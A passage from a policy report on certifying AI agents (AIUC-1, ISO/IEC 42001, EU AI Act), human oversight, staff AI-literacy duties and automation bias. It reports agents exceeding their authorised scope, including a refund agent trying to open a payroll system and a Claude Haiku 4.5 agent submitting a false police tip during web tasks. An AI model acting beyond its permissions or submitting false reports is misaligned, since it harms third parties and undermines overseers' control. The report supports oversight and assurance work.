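| Safety | 12 | Outside testers try to provoke harmful replies |
| Reliability | 4 | Its payment tool has transaction limits |
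| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves a change of model |
| Society | 2 | The vendor documents safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks |

The evidence behind these requirements varies in strength. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. The main evidence for the two society requirements is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so it is of little use for judging the agent built on top.

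AIUC lists "shoulds" and "mays" under each requirement, and the "mays" are mostly supplementary. Human approval for sensitive tool use is a "may". AIUC's filing also describes two whole requirements on human oversight as optional, one to flag high-risk outputs for human review and one to let users pause, stop or redirect the system. So a refund agent could apparently earn a certificate without asking a person to approve any payment. This is defensible for small refunds if a hard limit applies, but a buyer shouldn't take the certificate as proof of human oversight.

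Vendors must log inputs, processing steps and outputs and, under a separate requirement, track all tool calls. Tamper-evident logs are optional, as is a full trace that includes approvals and work delegated to other agents. This is a little odd, because AIUC urged the FSB to rely on such records instead of a model's chain of thought, and to treat reasoning summaries as "unverified explanations".

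### Control B006, from wording to evidence

Control B006 requires safeguards to stop agents "performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges". Under this control, the vendor should use technical restrictions to keep the agent within its authorised scope, for example by limiting it to approved services, and monitor for attempts to exceed that scope.

The refund agent's vendor could show an auditor the settings that limit the agent to the order system, the payment tool and the email service, along with a log of the alert triggered when the agent tried to open the payroll system. Aguardic, which sells software for this purpose, lists action logs and records of blocked tool calls as evidence. Aguardic's customers still have to write the list of approved actions. An instruction in a prompt, like Lemkin's code freeze, would not count as a technical restriction.

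B006 is less demanding about what the agent does inside an approved service. Checking each tool call against a policy before it runs, as AgenticRei does, is optional (a "may"). The size of a refund falls under another control, D003, which calls for transaction caps and checks on a tool call's parameters.

Another control, D004, requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund. The assessor tries forbidden actions, and the report records the pass criteria, the findings, any fixes and retests, and the remaining risk. The institution using the agent then decides whether it can accept that risk.

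It is harder to test whether an agent stays within its "intended scope" than whether it uses only the services on a list. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, came across a police tip form about an unsolved killing and submitted a false tip. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. Restricting the agent to certain services would not have helped if it was allowed to browse the web, and an assessor would have found the problem only by thinking to try such a form.

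### Testing and certificates so far

Auditors accredited by AIUC assess a vendor's controls every year. AIUC runs technical tests every quarter and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. That is far more than the furniture company's 300 trials, though the same caveats apply.

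More firms are offering AIUC-1 audits. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November, after holding provisional status while it completed an observed audit. The British certifier BSI also offers the audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

AIUC's filing gives no total number of certificates. An anonymous wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, lists the software companies UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as certified. Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that BlackLine, which makes financial software, announced its certification on 18 November. A longer list would show demand for certificates, but showing that certified agents cause less harm would require comparing incident rates for certified and uncertified agents that do similar work.

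### ISO/IEC 42001, EU conformity assessment and NIST

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the vendor has a working system for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. Drata's *Example evidence for not monitored controls ISO 42001* suggests uploading a risk policy, staff training records and minutes of committee meetings. A certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time, according to startiso.pages.dev's *Maintaining Compliance*. These documents could all be in order even if the refund agent had far too much access. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation around it.

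The EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. Article 43 lets the provider of the recruitment agent carry out this assessment itself. Outside assessment is mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need it under EU safety law. The provider then signs a declaration of compliance and adds the CE mark, so an applicant like Ms Novak couldn't tell from the mark whether anyone independent had checked the agent's compliance.

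| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU assessment of a recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A particular agent | An organisation's management system | A high-risk AI system |
| Who assesses | An auditor accredited by AIUC, plus AIUC's own tests | An accredited certification body | The provider |
| Typical evidence | Settings, logs, attack tests | Policies, training records, minutes | Technical documentation, quality management system |
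| When it is repeated | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Surveillance audits within a three-year cycle | After a substantial modification |
| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Required from December 2027 |

Harmonised standards are supposed to make the EU's assessment more precise. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single draft, prEN 18229-1. Neither a draft nor a certificate for AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 creates this presumption.

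The US standards agency, NIST, has mostly produced guidance. Zeltser notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offers no direct route to certification, and that its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity is also guidance. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which AIUC cites in its filing. AIUC-1 suggests using NIST's classification of attacks as a basis for adversarial testing.

### When the certified agent changes

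The main objection to certifying agents is that they change too often. Suppose the refund agent is certified in January, and in February the vendor switches to a new model and adds a tool for changing customers' bank details. The certificate is still valid, but it describes an agent the shop no longer uses.

Quarterly tests shorten this gap but do not eliminate it. If the agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, a fault introduced just after one test could affect about 180,000 requests before the next.

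AIUC-1 also requires vendors to decide which changes need formal approval. Its examples include a new model, added or removed guardrails, and a 10% change in test performance. However, the person who approves these changes works for the vendor. The 10% threshold has the same weakness as the furniture company's payment limit. Three updates that each reduce performance by 4% would each fall below the threshold, but together they would reduce it by more than 11%. The vendor should therefore compare each new version with the one the certifier tested, as well as with the previous version.

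The usual reply to this objection is continuous assurance, in which the assessor keeps checking the agent and certain changes trigger a new assessment. In its advice to the FSB, AIUC lists many possible triggers, including serious incidents and changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions, approval thresholds and memory. It prefers to reassess only the affected parts if the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected.

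Giving the refund agent a new model would require repeating the tests of its behaviour but not those of its payment cap. Before the shop raised the cap from $200 to $500, someone would have to review the limits and approval rules. The tool for changing bank details would give the agent an ability the certifier had not examined, so the certificate should not cover that tool until the assessor has tested it.

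This approach seems right, but it depends on the vendor reporting its changes. If the certificate listed the model version, tools and permissions, the shop could compare them with the agent it runs. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask which versions and data flows the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly results. Jenkins and colleagues want research on who monitors an agent for drift, who can suspend or revoke approval, and what evidence justifies recertification.

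The shop's own choices matter too, since it might connect the certified agent to a payment account with no spending limit. AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the system properly, and that the customer remains accountable.

### Who pays the assessor

The vendor chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, so a strict auditor risks losing clients. Zeltser saw this happen with SOC 2, an older attestation for service companies' controls, where promises of "fast and easy" audits threatened its credibility. He also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and could choose its safest one, then advertise the certificate on its home page.

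AIUC has its own conflicts of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. Neely goes further, arguing that the insurance premium "becomes the audit".

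The founders have a point, because an insurer that expects to pay for bad refunds has good reason to check whether the payment tool has a limit. But this incentive applies only to the agents that AIUC insures and the losses that its policies cover. A customer who is wrongly denied a $40 refund probably won't sue, so the insurer may never have to pay for her loss. A young company may also care more about winning customers this year than about claims three years from now.

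AIUC could reduce these conflicts by letting another organisation accredit the auditors, or by assigning an auditor to each vendor. In October 2026 it partnered with the AICPA, the US accountants' body that governs SOC 2, on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). This could remove one of the conflicts if the AICPA gains real authority over the auditors.

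Several independent testers would also reduce the risk of shared blind spots. AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". If its tests miss a kind of attack, every agent it certifies may be vulnerable to it. A certifier could check its auditors and testers as the furniture company tested Mr Ortiz, by occasionally giving them an agent with a known fault, such as a missing payment cap. It could then publish how often they find the fault.

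## Governance literacy: the EU duty to train staff

Someone at the company that uses a certified agent still has to supervise it. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required all providers and deployers of AI systems to take steps to address their staff's AI literacy. The duty applies however low the system's risk, so it covers refund and coding agents as well as recruitment agents. The EU weakened the duty in July 2026.

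### What changed in Article 4

The original article, quoted by Cabral (2025), required organisations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy "to their best extent". The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced the article on 27 July 2026. The consolidated text, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, differs from the original as follows:

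| | Original | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they can | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | Organisations need not guarantee any specific level |
| Duties on public bodies | None in this article | The Commission and member states must help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples; the European AI Board must recommend common objectives |

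The duty still covers contractors and others who work with AI systems on the organisation's behalf. Organisations must still consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that strict obligations would not suit every organisation and that they burden smaller companies in particular. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have gone further and replaced the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

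The EU dropped the stricter wording of Article 4 before anyone had tested it. That wording lapsed six days before national authorities could start enforcing the article on 2 August 2026. interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* points out that neither the Act nor the Commission had specified what "sufficient" meant. The change still matters, because an inspector could have asked under the old wording whether staff knew enough to do the job, whereas an employer can now answer that it supported their learning, even if they learned little.

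### What suffices, and who checks

The most detailed official guidance is the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers written before the amendment. Under this guidance, an organisation should at a minimum give its staff a general understanding of AI and of the systems it uses, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, and work out what staff need to know about the risks of each system. It should then fit the training to the people and the context. For example, employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should at least know that it can invent facts, while a human in the loop needs skills specific to the system she supervises.

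The European Commission warns that asking staff to read the instructions for use may not be enough. But it does not require a certificate, a particular course or a test of what employees know. It has collected more than 40 examples of literacy programmes, but copying one does not create a presumption of compliance, according to its *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty and can impose penalties under national law. The Commission considers a penalty more likely if poor training led to an incident. Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* reports that an Irish regulator expects to treat a breach as an aggravating or mitigating factor in wider cases rather than pursue it alone. Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes a similar approach in *AI literacy*, guidance it updated after the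 amendment. The agency rules out regular advance checks but warns that a lack of literacy can breach an organisation's duty of care, particularly if someone suffers harm. It recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part.

Such a record shows attendance, which is weak evidence of competence. Asking employees to rate their own knowledge would add little. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies with 2,765 participants and found almost no correlation (0.055) between self-rated and tested AI literacy. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. The paper also found no validated test of individuals that covers everything a supervisor of agents has to do, such as limiting an agent's permissions, noticing when new evidence has made its plan outdated, and checking that it has finished when it claims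 to have.

### Three kinds of knowledge

An overseer needs to know how the agent works and fails, the field it works in, and the rules that apply, including her own authority to stop it. Suppose a hospital uses an agent that reads the records of patients who are going home, looks up their allergies and drafts their prescriptions. An overseer has ten minutes to intervene before each prescription goes to the pharmacy.

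One night the allergy database goes down. The agent gets an empty reply, writes "no known allergies" and prescribes the antibiotic co-amoxiclav for Mrs Okafor, who is allergic to penicillin. Three different overseers could each fail her or the next patient:

| Overseer | What she lacks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An experienced pharmacist | Knowledge of the agent | She knows that co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin, but not that the agent writes "no known allergies" after a failed lookup, so she lets the prescription through |
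| A software engineer | Knowledge of medicines | She notices the failed lookup and finds "penicillin" in the paper file, but doesn't know that co-amoxiclav contains one |
| A newly hired pharmacist | Knowledge of the rules | She corrects the prescription but believes that only the IT department may stop the agent, which prepares forty more before morning |

A team could pool this knowledge, but only if its members can reach each other within ten minutes. The pharmacist needs to know what this agent does when a lookup fails, but she doesn't need a course on neural networks. As Verí notes, someone may manage an agent safely through a familiar workflow without being able to explain how the model is built.

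General AI courses are unlikely to teach that. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a training ladder with a separate level for supervising agents, above general literacy and using AI in a particular role. This level covers test cases, monitoring and escalation. For recruitment, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a checklist that includes whether overseers have learned to recognise when the input data or the context is unsuitable for the system.

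In its framework, Singapore's IMDA similarly recommends teaching people who oversee agents what the agents can do and how they commonly fail, for example by inventing facts or getting stuck in a loop after an error. It also advises employers to offer refreshers on new features and common mistakes, and to give staff a way to report the actions they override so that developers can improve the agent. The refreshers matter because an overseer's knowledge of an agent goes out of date with each update.

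### Does training reduce automation bias?

Trained people can still follow wrong advice. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group given recommendations without added errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

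The trial can't show that the training was useless, because it had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors losing correct help in three cases rather than being misled.

Warnings at the moment of decision appear to help. A later trial gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. But the traffic light was as much a second opinion as a warning, and doctors who rely on it could be misled when the other models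 share the error.

Outside medicine, the results of short courses are mixed. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after a lesson on prompting. After the lesson, the assistant copied people's mistaken rankings less often and gave better advice, but errors still spread through the conversations. Every participant received some form of lesson, so practice may explain part of the improvement. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

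Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people more. *Augmentation or erosion?* breaks down the mammogram study's results by the radiologists' experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, but from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, in which those at the higher level of training had about 91% lower odds of showing automation bias. Nobody can assign experience at random, so experienced radiologists may differ in other ways, and the second study was small. The differences are still large, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

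All these studies concern tools that give advice. Overseeing the prescription agent is harder in at least one respect, because the agent goes ahead unless the overseer intervenes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its agent would have the same effects as the tools in these trials.

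Training might work better if staff practised on wrong outputs. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI deliberately gives bad advice, and asks clinicians to make their own assessment before they see the AI's. This resembles the "forced error" mode that Spain's supervisory agency suggests. Such exercises would also produce a score, which the hospital could keep with the attendance list.

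### Losing the skill needed to check

If knowledge of the subject protects an overseer best, she could slowly lose that protection when an agent takes over the work that kept her in practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after. The study covered 1,443 patients but was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

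A randomised experiment suggests the same for people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which a supervisor of a coding agent has to do. The experiment tested whether people acquired a skill in one session, not whether they lose one over years.

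How people use the assistant probably matters too. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) links the way people converse with AI to how well they later perform tasks without it. In preliminary interviews for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, most doctors did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, though loss of skill came up as a risk.

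None of this research tested agents. The doctors in the colonoscopy study still performed every examination, but a pharmacist who supervises the prescription agent may write no prescriptions at all, so she is unlikely to keep her skills better than they did.

IMDA also worries about new staff, because agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks through which people learn a job. It warns that employees may no longer know how to carry out critical processes by hand when an agent breaks down. It advises organisations to identify each job's core skills and give people enough training and work to maintain those skills. The hospital could have each pharmacist write one day's prescriptions a week without the agent and compare her error rate from year to year. This would take up some of the labour the agent was meant to save, so managers will be tempted to drop it.

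### Does a training duty let designers off?

One objection to literacy duties is that they shift responsibility from the people who design an agent to the people who use it. If Mrs Okafor has an allergic reaction, the provider can blame the hospital's training, and the hospital can show that the pharmacist completed a course. The pharmacist would then take the blame for a fault that the provider could have fixed by making the agent write "allergy record unavailable" and hold the prescription.

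The EU's timetable strengthens this objection. Article 4 already applies, but providers of recruitment agents have no duty to design for human oversight under Article 14 until December 2027. The AI Act therefore requires the logistics firm to support its recruiter's AI literacy before it requires the software company to give her a stop button.

The reply is that no interface can replace a competent overseer. Designers can't foresee every case, and an alert is useless to someone who can't judge whether it matters. EPC's *AI literacy is not a luxury* similarly argues that enforcement after the fact cannot substitute for a public that understands what AI can do. Training staff does not release the provider from its own legal duties, however. Baum and colleagues argue that even if the deployer has to decide in advance what an agent should consider, Article 14's requirement of effective oversight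 still gives the provider design duties.

Design can replace some kinds of knowledge better than others, so both sides are partly right. If a clear message reported the failed lookup, the pharmacist would not need to learn about that fault. Ant International, a payments company in Singapore's case studies, goes further by letting subject experts and compliance officers read and edit an agent's procedure in plain language before software turns it into code. But an engineer with only ten minutes cannot learn from a message which antibiotics contain penicillin, and only the hospital can give an overseer the authority to stop the agent.

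Providers should therefore repair the faults they know about before anyone trains staff to watch for them. After an incident, an authority should first ask whether a reasonable change to the agent would have prevented the harm, and only then ask for the overseer's training record. If the hospital's course has to warn pharmacists about the same failed lookup two years in a row, the provider has left them to catch a fault it should have fixed.
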